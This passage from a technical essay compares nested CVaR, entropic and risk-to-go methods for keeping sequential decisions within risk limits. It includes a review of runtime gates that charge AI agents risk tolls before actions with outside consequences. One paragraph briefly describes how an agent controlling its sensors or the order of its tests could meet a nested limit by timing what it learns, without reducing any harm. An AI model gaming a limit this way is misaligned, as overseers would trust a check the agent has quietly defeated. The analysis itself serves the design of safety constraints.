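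Their theorem assumes time consistency, relevance and a continuity condition called the Fatou property: if a bounded sequence of losses converges to X, the risk of X is no higher than the lower limit of their risks. Such a measure is adapted-law invariant if and only if each step applies a static law-invariant measure to the conditional distribution of the next value:

ρ_t(X) = σ_t(distribution of ρ_{t+1}(X), given the information at t).

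The designer may choose any relevant law-invariant measures σ_t with the Fatou property, so nested CVaR is allowed again. If each σ_t is coherent, the composed measure is also coherent, and each σ_t is the largest value over some set of weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. One example is the mixture of 0.9 times CVaR and 0.1 times the expectation that removed the tie on the congested road, since the expectation is CVaR at level 1.

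The measure σ_t may change with the date but not with the state. A driver who uses a smaller CVaR level on ice than on a dry road has a time-consistent Markov risk measure, but not an adapted-law-invariant one, because the same distribution of outcomes has a different risk on ice than on a dry road.

The purpose of a risk limit determines whether risk should depend on when the agent receives information. Dependence makes sense for a bank that has to hold capital against a position every month, because bad news in March costs money in March even if the position recovers by June. It also makes sense if the designer fears a new modelling error at every step. But if the limit is meant to keep crashes below one in 400 episodes, the timing of information should not matter, because a crash does the same damage whether or not a warning preceded it.

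Early information is valuable if the robot can act on it, but the episode distribution already includes that benefit. If the robot can pull over when the main brake fails, fewer episodes end in a crash, and episode CVaR falls. Nested CVaR changes even if the robot can do nothing with the information. Adding a sensor that reports when the main brake has failed splits one step into two and raises the robot's nested CVaR from 0.05 to 1.

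Extra information can also lower the score. In the example where a loss X scores 10 in both states tomorrow, its nested CVaR is 10. If nobody announces the state tomorrow and everything resolves in one step, its CVaR is 12.5. Under a limit of 11, the announcement alone makes X acceptable. An agent that controls its own sensors or the order of its tests could meet a nested limit by choosing when it learns things, without making any bad outcome less likely.

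A nested limit is also harder to check in practice. Beiglböck and colleagues defend ordinary law invariance partly because observations of a loss can reveal only its distribution. An inspector with records of 10,000 finished episodes can estimate their CVaR or count the crashes. To check a nested limit, the inspector also needs the probabilities at every intermediate state, which usually come from the agent's own model. For a limit on how often an episode ends badly, these seem to be good reasons to require ordinary law invariance.

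### The entropic measure as a limit

If the designer does insist on it, and also wants time consistency, the remaining choice is γ. A limit on the entropic measure has one strong consequence. If (1/γ) log E[exp(γX)] ≤ d, then for every x,

P(X ≥ x) ≤ exp(−γ(x − d)).

If the entropic risk of a loss X is at most d, then exp(γX) has expectation at most exp(γd), so by Markov's inequality the probability that X reaches x is at most exp(−γ(x − d)). This bound holds for every x and falls exponentially as x grows. For nonnegative losses, a CVaR limit of d bounds the probability of a loss of x or more only by αd/x, for x above d. An entropic limit therefore limits the probability of very large losses much more tightly, provided that γ is large enough for the bound to matter.

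The uninsured car shows how much depends on γ:

| γ per dollar | Entropic risk of the car | Chance of losing $10,000 that is as risky as a certain loss of $2,500 | Bound on the probability of losing $10,000 (true value 0.5%) | Entropic risk if the major accident costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | $295 | 16.5% | 38% | $947,017 |
| 0.001 | $4,718 | 0.051% | 0.51% | $994,702 |

With γ = 0.0001, the bound is almost useless. With γ = 0.001, it is nearly exact, but the commuter would have to regard a certain loss of $2,500 as no worse than about a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing $10,000, which few people would.

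The designer can use the third column to choose γ by deciding which gambles are equally bad. Alternatively, if a loss x should have probability at most δ, the designer can set γ = log(1/δ)/(x − d). For a probability of 0.5% at $10,000 and a limit of d = $3,000, γ is about 0.00076. Meeting this limit guarantees the probability bound, but is not necessary for it. The car loses $10,000 with probability exactly 0.5%, yet its entropic risk with this γ is about $3,180, which is over the limit.

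Acciaio and Penner derive the entropic measure as a capital requirement, the smallest payment that makes a position acceptable to someone with exponential utility. d is therefore easy to interpret as an amount of money, but γ still has to come from the designer's preferences.

The last column shows the effect of raising the cost of the major accident from $10,000 to $1 million. This multiplies CVaR at 0.05 by about 31, but it multiplies the entropic risk with γ = 0.0001 by more than 3,000. Once γK is large, the entropic risk counts a loss of size K with small probability p as about K − log(1/p)/γ, so the low probability subtracts a fixed amount, however large the loss. For the same reason, a γ chosen for small losses makes the agent treat rare huge losses as almost certain, and a γ chosen for huge losses makes it almost indifferent to risk in small ones.

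Exponential weights also make the measure hard to estimate. With γ = 0.001, the major accident contributes about 98% of E[exp(γX)], although it happens in only one winter in 200. A sample of 100 winters contains no major accident 61% of the time, and the estimate is then about $600 instead of $4,718. For CVaR, such a sample gives about $2,500 instead of $3,250.

The theorem implies that the risks of independent losses add exactly: ρ_0(X + Y) = ρ_0(X) + ρ_0(Y). This helps an agent whose steps are independent, because it can divide a risk limit among them, but it suits a fleet of cars badly. With γ = 0.001, a hundred independent uninsured cars have an entropic risk of about $472,000, the cost of 47 major accidents, although the owner should expect only one every two winters. Pooling makes the total loss much more predictable relative to its size, but the entropic risk per car does not fall.

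If the loss is simply 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, none of this matters. The entropic risk of a failure with probability p is (1/γ) log(1 + p(exp(γ) − 1)), which increases with p, so a limit of c on it is equivalent to

p ≤ (exp(γc) − 1)/(exp(γ) − 1).

With γ = 3 and c = 0.1, the failure probability may be at most 1.8%, a limit the designer could have written directly. The entropic measure also does not make such a limit easier to keep when the agent re-plans, since the lottery plan broke its limit even though the measure was time consistent.

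### Proposals for AI agents

Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes charging an AI agent for the risk of each action with outside consequences, such as a payment, an email or a change to a database. Before the agent acts, a gate calculates a toll, which is the risk of the action minus the risk of a safe default that the contract fixes in advance, such as saving a draft instead of sending the email. The agent starts with a budget, and the gate allows an action only if a cautious estimate of its toll is no more than the remaining budget. Otherwise the gate blocks the action, substitutes the default or asks a human. The reference measure for the tolls is entropic, although Chen's results need only a convex nested measure.

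Chen proves that, if the estimates are high enough with probability 1 − δ, the true tolls of the executed actions total no more than the initial budget with at least that probability. This does not prove that tolls reduce the agent's losses, and he gives reasons why they might not. For example, the agent may refuse because it has no safer substitute for an action with a high toll.

Time consistency could give Chen's budget a stronger guarantee than he claims. Suppose the estimates are never too low, and each toll assumes the agent takes only safe defaults from then on. Then the risk of the whole episode, measured at the start, is at most the risk of always taking the defaults plus the budget. Each toll is a known amount when the gate charges it, so by translation invariance it offsets the risk that its action adds, and the recursion carries the sum back to the start. Repeated use of a static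 CVaR would not give this bound. Nested CVaR would, but its tolls would depend on whether a tool reports its result in one message or several, which would be an odd thing for an insurer to charge for and which an operator could exploit. The entropic measure avoids this dependence, so it is a sensible choice here.

Its weakness is γ, which Chen gives no rule for choosing. With γ = 0.001 per dollar, a 1% chance of losing $100 has a risk of $1.05, barely above its expected loss of $1, but a 1% chance of losing $1 million has a risk of about $995,000. An agent that handles both refunds and large trades would need a different γ for each, and then the tolls would no longer add up to the risk of a single total loss. The probability δ is also a problem, because exponential weights can make a rare failure of the estimates dominate the entropic risk.

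Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply the entropic measure to financial firms that use many AI agents. In their model, harmful actions arrive at random times at rate Λ over a period T, and each one costs R times a random severity. If severities follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/b, the entropic risk of the harmful actions is

ΛTR/(b − γR),

compared with an expected loss of ΛTR/b. With b = 3 and γR = 1.2, the risk is 1.67 times the expected loss. With γR = 2.9, it is 30 times, and from γR = 3 it is infinite. For severities with a heavier tail, such as the lognormal distribution, it is infinite for every positive γ. In their simulations with lognormal severities, the estimate went from 13.9 to 66.9, 38.0 and 89.9 as the sample grew, and capping the severity brought it down to a stable 2.72.

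Nagaraj and Lee conclude that firms must remove the agent's ability to cause the largest harms, since the problem otherwise has no finite answer. That may be good advice, but the infinite value comes from the exponential weighting, and the CVaR of the same lognormal loss is finite. Capping the severity makes the entropic risk finite, but when the cap is large, the result depends mostly on where the designer sets it. Nagaraj and Lee also state that all their parameters are illustrative, and they leave calibration open.

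The entropic measure was chosen so that later evaluations would not contradict an earlier decision to accept a risk. Time consistency does not guarantee this. The entropic risk of driving all winter tripled after a forecast of a hard winter, so a firm could accept such a plan in autumn and reject it later. The case against the alternative is also slightly wrong. Repeated expected shortfall, or nested CVaR, is time consistent by construction, but it was described as time inconsistent because it differs from expected shortfall applied once to the total. Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem allows the repeated and static measures to be equal only in the entropic family.

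Both proposals focus mainly on irreversible actions, such as a transfer that nobody can recall. When the size of the loss varies, the entropic measure bounds large losses in a way that CVaR does not. If the designer only wants to prevent such an action, a limit on its probability is just as strict and doesn't require choosing γ.

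## How much more cautious nested measures are

A designer who rejects the entropic measure can still nest CVaR, but the usual objection is that this makes an agent far too cautious. Roorda and Schumacher (2015) describe the problem for regulators in *Weakly Time Consistent Concave Valuations and their Dual Representations*. A firm that agrees to apply CVaR at 0.5% each year faces a tail average of a tail average over two years, which they call overly conservative. Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian report the same complaint from managers in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, but found that nobody had established how far it was true. Nested CVaR can be enormously larger than the CVaR of the total loss, but the difference depends on how the loss comes about, and sometimes nested CVaR is smaller.

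### One hundred fair steps

Suppose the loss of an episode is the sum of 100 independent moves, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The worst 5% of outcomes for any single move are all +1, so nested CVaR at 0.05 adds 1 for every move and reaches 100. This is the largest possible loss, and it has a probability of about one in 10³⁰. The total loss has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, and its episode CVaR at 0.05 is about 20.5.

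If the agent evaluates the same moves in larger blocks, the nested value falls:

| Moves per step | Number of steps | Nested CVaR at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 20.5 |
| 50 | 2 | 28.9 |
| 25 | 4 | 41.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 64.7 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

Good and bad moves cancel within a block before the agent takes a tail average, but not across blocks. If the blocks were exactly normal, each of n blocks would have a standard deviation of 10/√n and a CVaR of 2.06 times that. The nested value would then be n × 2.06 × 10/√n = 20.6√n, which grows without limit as n increases. In the table it stops at 100 only because no move can lose more than 1.

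The nested score therefore depends on the number of decision steps, even when the danger is the same. Speeding up a controller from 10 to 40 decisions per second doubles the nested CVaR of the same normally distributed drift. For Roorda and Schumacher's firm, if losses in the two years are independent and normal, the nested figure is about 41% higher than the episode figure. To give the same figure, a single CVaR over both years would need a level of about 0.006% instead of 0.5%.

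Pichler and Schlotter (2020), in *Quantification of Risk in Classical Models of Finance*, study nested risk measures as the time step shrinks towards zero. One example uses a standard model in which a share price goes up or down by a fixed factor at each step. They measure risk by the mean semideviation, which is the expected loss plus β times the average amount by which the loss exceeds its mean. For someone who holds the share, the nested value is the expected price with the probability of a rise lowered from p to p(1 − β(1 − p)). As the steps get shorter, p approaches 0.5, so with β = 0.4 the lowered probability approaches 0.4. Because it stays near 0.4 while the number of steps grows, the nested value of the share falls to zero.

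The remedy is to make β proportional to √Δt, where Δt is the length of a step. Pichler and Schlotter call a family of coherent measures divisible if the risk of a normal disturbance with variance Δt, divided by Δt, tends to a constant s as Δt goes to zero, and the risk of any loss with mean zero is at most a fixed multiple of √Δt times the size of the loss. The nested risk of a random drift over a time T then tends to s × T, however the designer divides T into steps.

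CVaR can be adapted in the same way. With n steps, the designer keeps the level at 0.05 but at each step puts a weight of only 1/√n on CVaR and the rest on the expectation. The random walk then scores about 20.5 with 1, 2, 4 or 10 steps. With 100 steps it scores 10, because the outcome of a single move cannot be worse than +1, so the CVaR of each step is only 1.

Under this scaling, nested risk grows in proportion to the length of the episode, while the episode CVaR of a random walk without drift grows with its square root. A weight that makes the two agree for a one-hour task therefore makes the nested score twice the episode CVaR for a four-hour task. Pichler and Schlotter also prove that, for processes that move continuously, every divisible family of one-step measures has the same effect in the limit, which is to add s times the volatility to the drift in the unfavourable direction. With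 very short steps, choosing between coherent measures therefore amounts to choosing the number s.

### Losses that come without warning

The nested value of the random walk grows because the agent sees the loss build up. Suppose instead that a robot has a 0.01% chance of crashing at each of 100 steps, with a loss of 1 and no sign of danger beforehand. It crashes in 0.995% of episodes, so its episode CVaR at 0.05 is 0.199. The imaginary adversary behind nested CVaR can multiply the chance of a crash at each step by 20, to 0.2%, so the nested CVaR is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ = 0.181. It stays at 0.181 if each step is divided into ten shorter ones with a tenth of the risk. Here nested CVaR is slightly less cautious than episode CVaR, and the time step hardly matters. The robot with two brakes scored so badly because the failure of the main brake was a warning, which let the adversary use its factor of 20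 twice.

The difference can be larger when only some crashes come with a warning. Suppose 5% of episodes end in a crash. In half of these, the robot learns at the first step that it will crash, and in the other half it gets no warning. The episode CVaR at 0.05 is 1. If there is no warning at the first step, the remaining chance of a crash is 2.5/97.5 = 2.56%, which gives a CVaR of 0.513. At the start, the worst 5% of first-step outcomes are the 2.5% with a warning and another 2.5% without one, so the nested CVaR is (1 + 0.513)/2 = 0.756, and the robot would satisfy a nested limit of 0.8.

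Nesting also lowers the score of the loss X from the discussion of time consistency, which has a nested CVaR of 10 and an episode CVaR of 12.5. Iancu and colleagues show that the difference can be arbitrarily large if an episode can also bring gains. Their example uses CVaR at 0.75 and has 16 equally likely outcomes in four branches of four. Two of the branches always lose 1. In each of the other two, two outcomes lose 1 and two gain an amount M. The worst 75% of outcomes are the twelve that lose 1, so the episode CVaR is 1. But the worst three outcomes within an uncertain branch include one gain, so that branch scores (2 − M)/3. The nested CVaR is the average of the worst three branch scores, 1, 1 and (2 − M)/3, which is (8 − M)/9. With M = 100 this is about −10, which looks like a large gain.

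They also rearrange the outcomes to get the opposite result. If three branches each have three losses of 1 and one gain of M, and every outcome in the fourth is a gain of M, the nested CVaR is 1 and the episode CVaR is (3 − M)/4. So at the same level, neither measure bounds the other in general.

### When one measure bounds the other

The adversary in episode CVaR at level α can multiply any probability by at most 1/α. The nested adversary, with levels α₁, α₂, …, αₙ, can multiply the probability of a whole episode by at most 1/(α₁α₂…αₙ). If the product of the levels is at least α, the episode adversary can do everything the nested adversary can, so nested CVaR never exceeds episode CVaR. Iancu and colleagues prove that this condition is also necessary in their two-step model. *Martingale Characterizations of Risk-Averse Stochastic Optimization Problems* (2018) also bounds nested CVaR by a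 single CVaR.

When the product α₁α₂…αₙ is smaller than α, nested CVaR can be larger than episode CVaR. For losses that are never negative, it is at most α/(α₁α₂…αₙ) times as large. If every level is 0.05, this factor is 20 for two steps and 400 for three. The example with two brakes reaches the factor of 20 exactly, with an episode CVaR of 0.05 and a nested CVaR of 1.

A designer with a safety limit usually wants a bound in the other direction, so that any plan within the nested limit is also within the episode limit. Iancu and colleagues compare several ways of combining two one-step measures. The commuter who drives all winter, and hears a forecast before the first Monday, shows how far apart they can be:

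| Measure before the forecast | Measure after the forecast | Risk of driving all winter | Compared with episode CVaR, for any loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 0.05 | Expectation | $725 | never higher |
| Expectation | CVaR at 0.05 | $2,500 | never higher |
| CVaR at 0.224 | CVaR at 0.224 | $3,171 | never higher |
| Episode CVaR at 0.05 | | $3,250 | |
| CVaR at 0.05 | CVaR at 0.05 | $5,500 | can be higher or lower |
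| Worst case | CVaR at 0.05 | $5,500 | can be higher or lower |
| CVaR at 0.05 | Worst case | $10,000 | never lower |

The level 0.224 is the square root of 0.05, so the product of the two levels is 0.05.

The last row is an upper bound because replacing each loss by the worst loss still possible after the forecast never makes any outcome better, and CVaR is monotone. The row above it shows that the order matters. Iancu and colleagues give an example with four outcomes, but the printed probabilities sum to 1.1. In a corrected version, one branch has a loss of 1 with probability 0.1 and no loss with probability 0.4, and the other has a loss of 0.4 with probability 0.3 and no loss with probability 0.2. Each branch has a CVaR at 0.5 of 0.4, so the worst branch also has 0.4. But the worst half of all outcomes includes losses from both branches, and its average is (0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4)/0.5 = 0.44.

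### The tightest safe replacement

For any coherent episode measure, there is a smallest coherent and time-consistent measure that never falls below it. Iancu and colleagues prove that rectangularisation, a construction from earlier work, produces this measure. The designer starts from the set of alternative probability distributions that defines the episode measure and collects, for each state, the next-step probabilities that each distribution implies. The adversary may then choose from these separately in each state, even if no distribution in the original set contains the resulting combination.

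Someone tosses a coin twice and loses 100 if the two results differ. The probability of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, the same for both tosses, and the episode measure takes the less favourable of the two. Under both biases the results differ with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the risk is 48. Rectangularisation lets the adversary change the bias between tosses, which enlarges the set of distributions from two to eight. The adversary can then make tails more likely after heads and heads more likely after tails, so the results differ with probability 0.6 and the risk rises to 60.

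For episode CVaR at level α, the construction gives a nested measure built from one-step CVaRs. The level in each state depends on P, the probability, as judged at the start, that the agent reaches that state. If P is above 1 − α, the level is (P − 1 + α)/P. Otherwise, the agent must use the worst case. With α = 0.05, a state with P = 0.97 gets a level of about 2%, and any state with P of 0.95 or less gets the worst case.

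This happens because the episode adversary can spread its weight over the whole tree. If the outcomes outside a state have a total probability of at least α, the adversary can put any amount of weight on them without exceeding its cap. It can then give the good outcomes inside the state no weight, so that under its weights the worst outcome is certain once the agent reaches the state.

A nested limit that guarantees an episode CVaR limit at 0.05 amounts to worst-case planning almost everywhere after the first step. The nested measure is 100 for the random walk and $10,000 for the commuter, the worst case in each. Iancu and colleagues advise regulators who want a safe replacement for CVaR to use levels that become stricter over time. Their advice is correct, but many tasks have no plan that meets such a limit.

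The price of a bound in either direction is easy to compute for two steps with N equally likely outcomes each. If α lies between 1/N² and 1/N, the best lower bound uses the level √α at both steps, and the episode CVaR of a non-negative loss is at most N√α times as large. The tightest upper bound is at most N²α times the episode CVaR, which is the square of the other factor. For α = 0.05:

| Outcomes per step | Episode CVaR is at most this multiple of the best lower bound | Tightest upper bound is at most this multiple of episode CVaR |
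|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.24 | 5 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 20 |

With more than 20 outcomes per step, the upper bound's factor is N, which grows without limit as the designer describes the world in finer detail.

These formulas apply only to CVaR. For law-invariant measures in general, Iancu and colleagues prove that computing the factors is NP-hard even for one period, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. To compare two measures, an algorithm has to find the event that they weight most differently. The proof constructs two measures whose ratio peaks at one exact probability. Deciding whether any event has that probability amounts to deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a given total, which is a standard hard problem. Even for CVaR, the time needed to compute how loose a lower bound is grows very quickly with the number of steps.

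### What nested policies cost in practice

A bound on scores does not determine how differently an agent will behave, because scores can be many times too high and still rank the available plans sensibly. In an example from Rudloff and colleagues, where an investor chooses between a safe and a risky asset, behaviour changes a lot. An investor who commits to the episode plan has an expected final wealth of 1.31 and a worst outcome of 0.75. One who uses the nested version of the same measure never buys the risky asset and ends with exactly 1, giving up an expected gain of 31%.

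Zhang and Godin measured the difference on a more realistic task, their year-long option hedge. The option was on four bank shares and was worth about $12, and they tested the nested and the episode policy on 10,000 simulated price paths. For CVaR at 0.05, with the logarithmic error score in training, the results per option were:

| | Trained on nested CVaR | Trained on episode CVaR |
|---|---|---|
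| Average result | loss of $1.11 | gain of $0.22 |
| Standard deviation | $1.71 | $2.64 |
| Episode CVaR, option with one year to run | $4.89 | $4.16 |
| Episode CVaR, option with six months to run | $3.64 | $4.35 |
| Episode CVaR, option with two months to run | $3.58 | $4.63 |

Over the full year, the nested policy cost $1.33 more on average, about a tenth of the option's price, and its worst 5% of results were 18% worse. Its results varied less because it held fewer shares. Zhang and Godin explain that the other policy holds more shares because their average return provides a cushion against shortfalls at the end. The figures in the table also depend partly on the error score used in training. With the other five scores, the nested policy's one-year CVaR ranged from $4.84 to $5.37.

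The scores differed far more than the results. As a charge for writing the option, the episode CVaR was about $16, while the network's estimate of the nested CVaR was $137. A slower method that simulates many next states gave $150 for the same policy. The ratio of the nested to the episode figure rose from 7.2 at a level of 0.075 to 18.5 at 0.01. Both charges include the option's price, which the seller receives in advance. Without it, the expected tail loss is about $4 by the episode measure and $125 by the nested measure, a ratio of about 30.

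So nested CVaR did moderate harm as an objective and would be useless as a limit. If a firm capped the charge at $20, the nested policy would exceed the cap by a factor of seven, although its actual tail losses are close to those of the best policy. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis, 2026) avoids the problem by optimising the episode measure directly.

Sengupta (2026), in *Depth or Description?*, tested nesting in a different kind of agent, a planner that decides whether to act at once or pay for more information first. The planner scores an action by a mixture of its expected loss and its CVaR. When it values a question, by default it takes a plain average over the possible answers. The alternative applies the mixture to the answers too, which makes the measure nested and time consistent.

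In a worked example, an action gains 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 1 with probability 0.1. A test costs 0.02 and reads "calm" in 90% of safe cases and 50% of dangerous ones. The risk measure is an equal mixture of the expected loss and CVaR at 0.2, so a negative risk is a net gain. Acting at once has a risk of −0.4. After a calm reading, acting has a risk of −0.651, and after an alarm it is best to do nothing. With a plain average over the two readings, testing first has a risk of 0.02 − 0.86 × 0.651 = −0.54, so the planner tests. The nested rule gives extra weight to the possible alarm, which raises the risk of testing first to −0.358, so the planner acts at once.

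Here the nested rule and the episode measure lead to the same choice. Over whole episodes, testing first has an expected loss of −0.74 and a CVaR of 0.22, so the mixture is −0.26, which is worse than −0.4. However, testing would halve the probability of losing 1, from 10% to 5%.

Sengupta then compared the two rules on 300 random problems. Each had a rare bad state, a bold action that lost 2, 4 or 8 in that state, a hedge, the option to wait, and two or three costly sensors, one of which could detect the bad state. The effect depended heavily on the weight on CVaR:

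- With a weight of 0.5 and a level of 0.05, the nested rule lowered the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 0.024 when the planner looked one question ahead, and by 0.040 when it looked two ahead. It raised the average loss by 0.027 and 0.037. At a level of 0.2 neither change was detectable.
- With a weight of 0.25, the nested rule made the tail worse. The average loss in the worst 10% rose by about 0.10, and the chance of losing at least half of the bold action's maximum loss rose by a third.
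- With all the weight on CVaR at 0.05, the planner always waited.

The result for a weight of 0.25 should worry a designer most. A useful test separates good prospects from bad ones, and the nested rule counts that spread as risk. A mildly cautious planner therefore tested less often and took the bold action without knowing whether the bad state had occurred. The problems were artificial, and Sengupta compared nesting with a plain average over answers, not with the best plan under an episode measure. But the mechanism does not depend on those details, and it matters for any agent that can gather information before it acts.

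### Choosing a level for each step

A designer might hope to correct the excess by picking a milder level for each step. The random walk and the robot that crashes without warning show why one level cannot suit both. Each has 100 steps, and the aim is to match episode CVaR at 0.05:

| Level at each step | Nested CVaR of the random walk (episode CVaR 20.5) | Nested CVaR of the sudden crash (episode CVaR 0.199) |
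|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.181 |
| 0.83 | 20.5 | 0.012 |
| 0.97 | 3.0 | 0.010 |

With a per-step level of 0.05, the nested CVaR is almost equal to the episode CVaR for the crash but five times as large for the random walk. A level of 0.83 gives the right value for the random walk, but for the crash it gives little more than the crash probability of 0.00995. A level of 0.97 is the hundredth root of 0.05, so its product over the episode is 0.05. The nested CVaR at this level is never larger than the episode CVaR, and it is too small by a factor of 7 for the random walk and 19 for the crash.

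Shrinking the weight on CVaR instead of changing the level does not solve this. With a weight of 0.1 on CVaR at 0.05, the adversary can multiply the chance of a sudden crash by only 0.9 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9, so the crash scores 0.029. As shorter steps shrink the weight further, this factor approaches 1, and the measure loses the risk aversion to crashes that the designer wanted. The square-root rule suits gradual drift, which is the case Pichler and Schlotter analyse.

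An agent that faces both kinds of loss needs separate treatment for each, such as a scaled CVaR for the gradual costs and a limit on the probability of a crash. If a designer nests a single measure anyway, it is best to tune the per-step level. The designer can train a policy at one level, simulate whole episodes, estimate their CVaR, and make the level stricter or milder until the episode limit holds. A stricter level may not always help, since the planner with a small weight on CVaR had worse tails than one that ignored the risk in the answers. The estimate applies only to the policy that produced it, so the designer has to repeat the simulation after every change to the level, the length of a step or the information the agent receives.

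## Carrying the remaining risk allowance forward

Tuning the level of a nested measure only approximates the limit the designer wanted. When that limit is on a failure probability, a more direct fix is for the agent to keep the original limit, work out how much of it is left each time it re-plans, and plan with the remainder.

### What a survivor may still risk

Suppose an episode may fail with probability at most δ, and the agent has survived some steps that had a probability p of failure, judged from the start. If it now accepts a probability q of failing in the rest of the episode, the whole episode fails with probability p + (1 − p)q. To keep this at or below δ, the agent needs

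q ≤ (δ − p)/(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1 and p = 0.05, the remaining allowance is 0.05/0.95 = 0.0526, whereas an agent that renewed its allowance would use 0.1. The remaining allowance is slightly more than 0.05 because it applies only to the 95% of episodes that have not yet failed.

The earlier agent, which spread a fresh 10% allowance over the remaining steps after every step, failed in 27% of ten-step episodes. With the formula, the same agent fails in exactly 10%. It plans a risk of 1.05% for each of the ten steps. When it solves the problem again after the first step, it spreads the smaller remaining allowance over nine steps and gets 1.05% again.

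The formula assumes that the agent knows it has survived. In *RAO*, Santana, Thiébaux and Williams derive the corresponding quantity, called execution risk, for agents that cannot observe their state directly. Execution risk includes the probability that the agent has already failed without noticing.

The formula also gives every survivor the same allowance. *Bi-directional Value Learning for Risk-aware Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) defines the risk of a robot's plan as one minus the expected product of the survival probabilities of its actions. It takes an expectation because later survival probabilities depend on where the robot ends up. A robot that a gust has pushed towards a wall faces more danger than one in the middle of the corridor, so a good plan may need to give them different allowances.

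### One allowance for each next state

Chow and Pavone let the agent choose these allowances together with its action. The allowance left for the rest of the episode, which they call the risk-to-go, becomes part of the state. The agent is then in a state (x, r), where x is the ordinary state and r is the allowance. It picks an action u and a function r′ that gives an allowance r′(x′) to each possible next state x′. The Bellman equation is

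V(x, r) = min over u and r′ of { c(x, u) + E[V(x′, r′(x′))] }, subject to d(x, u) + ρ(r′(x′)) ≤ r.

Here c is the cost that the agent minimises, d is the loss that counts towards the limit, and ρ is the one-step risk measure. The allowance for each next state must be at least the lowest risk that any plan can achieve from there, and V is infinite if r is too small for any choice to satisfy the constraint.

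The constraint works because ρ is monotone. If the risk of the rest of the plan is at most r′(x′) in every next state x′, the risk of the whole plan from x is at most d(x, u) + ρ(r′(x′)), which the constraint keeps at or below r. For a failure probability, ρ is the expectation. A state in which the agent has just failed needs an allowance of 1, so the constraint becomes p × 1 + (1 − p)q ≤ δ, which is the survivor's formula.

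The expectation satisfies the recursion, so for a failure probability this method enforces exactly the limit the designer set. Episode CVaR does not satisfy the recursion and needs a different extra state, but the method does work for nested CVaR. In the congested-road example, suppose that congestion has probability 0.25 and the nested CVaR at 0.5 may be at most 9. The plan with the lowest expected cost is to drive fast on both kinds of road. Its value is 12 in congestion and 6 on a clear road, so its nested CVaR is (0.25 × 12 + 0.25 × 6)/0.5 = 9. Neither speed meets a limit of 9 in congestion, but a driver who carries the risk-to-go has an allowance of 12 there and keeps to the plan.

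Chow and Pavone also give a formula for updating the allowance once the agent has an optimal plan. If R(x) is the risk of that plan from state x, the next allowance is

r′ = r + R(x′) − R(x).

Each next state's allowance is the plan's risk from that state onward, plus any unused part of the limit. By translation invariance, these allowances satisfy the constraint exactly. The plan also stays optimal in every state it can reach. If some next state had a better continuation within its allowance, the agent could have included it in the original plan without breaking the limit, so the original plan would not have been optimal. The formula takes the optimal plan as given, so the agent must first find that plan by solving the Bellman equation or by some other method.

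When risk is measured as a failure probability, the remaining allowance is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. *A Martingale Approach and Time-Consistent Sampling-based Algorithms for Risk Management* (2013) builds its method for continuous systems on this property, using a martingale to represent the agent's risk tolerance as information arrives.

### The lottery with a moving allowance

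In the lottery, a person who kept a fixed 30% limit on bankruptcy planned to squander after a win, then abandoned that plan. The risk-to-go solution works backward from the end. After a win, an allowance of at least 1 permits squandering, and one between 0.05 and 1 permits only saving. After a loss, squandering needs an allowance of at least 0.4 and saving needs at least 0.2. At the start, the average of the two allowances, weighted 0.1 for a win and 0.9 for a loss, must be at most 0.3. As before, the best plan within that limit is to squander only after a win, which needs 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

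The update formula then gives

- after a win, 0.3 + 1 − 0.28 = 1.02,
- after a loss, 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.28 = 0.22.

A winner who re-plans may still squander, and a loser must still save, so the first plan survives.

Chow and Pavone work through the same lottery and reach the wrong plan. They report that always saving is optimal, with allowances of 0.165 and 0.315, but their constraint permits a better plan. The person squanders after a win both before and after re-planning, but the mistake makes risk-to-go appear to prevent this.

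In Haviv's example, by contrast, an agent that re-plans using risk-to-go still chooses action a. The branch without a choice uses 10 of the 12.5 percentage points, which leaves an allowance of 5% in the other branch, and action b needs 10%.

### What the extra state costs

The allowance is a continuous number, so the agent can no longer store one value for each ordinary state. With a grid of 100 allowance levels, the commuter's 24 combinations of week and road condition become 2,400. Choosing r′ is the larger burden, because for every state, allowance and action, the agent needs one number for each possible next state. Chow and Pavone point out that this optimisation can be large and is generally not convex, so a solver may return a poor solution. The agent also has to compute the lowest achievable risk from each state beforehand.

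Some other methods carry even more information forward. Carpentier and colleagues recover time consistency by using the whole probability distribution of the state as the state variable, and *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* adds a variable that is a function.

At the other extreme, *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid and Fochesato, 2023) adds a single bit that records whether the episode has been safe so far. One bit can be enough because the agent can replace the limit on failure probability with a penalty λ for failure, and minimise expected cost plus λ times the probability of failure. This problem has no limit, so re-planning with the same λ changes nothing. The designer raises λ until the failure probability is low enough.

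However, a small change in the price may move the probability of bankruptcy from below the limit to above it. In the lottery, squandering after a loss adds 10 to satisfaction and 20 percentage points to the probability of bankruptcy, while squandering after a win adds 20 and 95 points. At a price just above 0.5 per point, the person always saves, and the probability of bankruptcy is 18.5%. Just below 0.5, the person squanders after a loss, and the probability is 36.5%. No price gives exactly 30%, so the person has to randomise between the two plans, choosing the riskier one with probability 0.64. Schmid and Fochesato show that a mixture of two deterministic policies is optimal in general. In the lottery, the mixture gives an expected satisfaction of 17.75 instead of 14, and the winner always saves. The odd plan was optimal only because the person could not take just part of the risk of squandering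 after a loss. But a person who has drawn the riskier plan now faces a 36.5% probability of bankruptcy, so randomising creates the same conflict between the limit at the start and the limit later.

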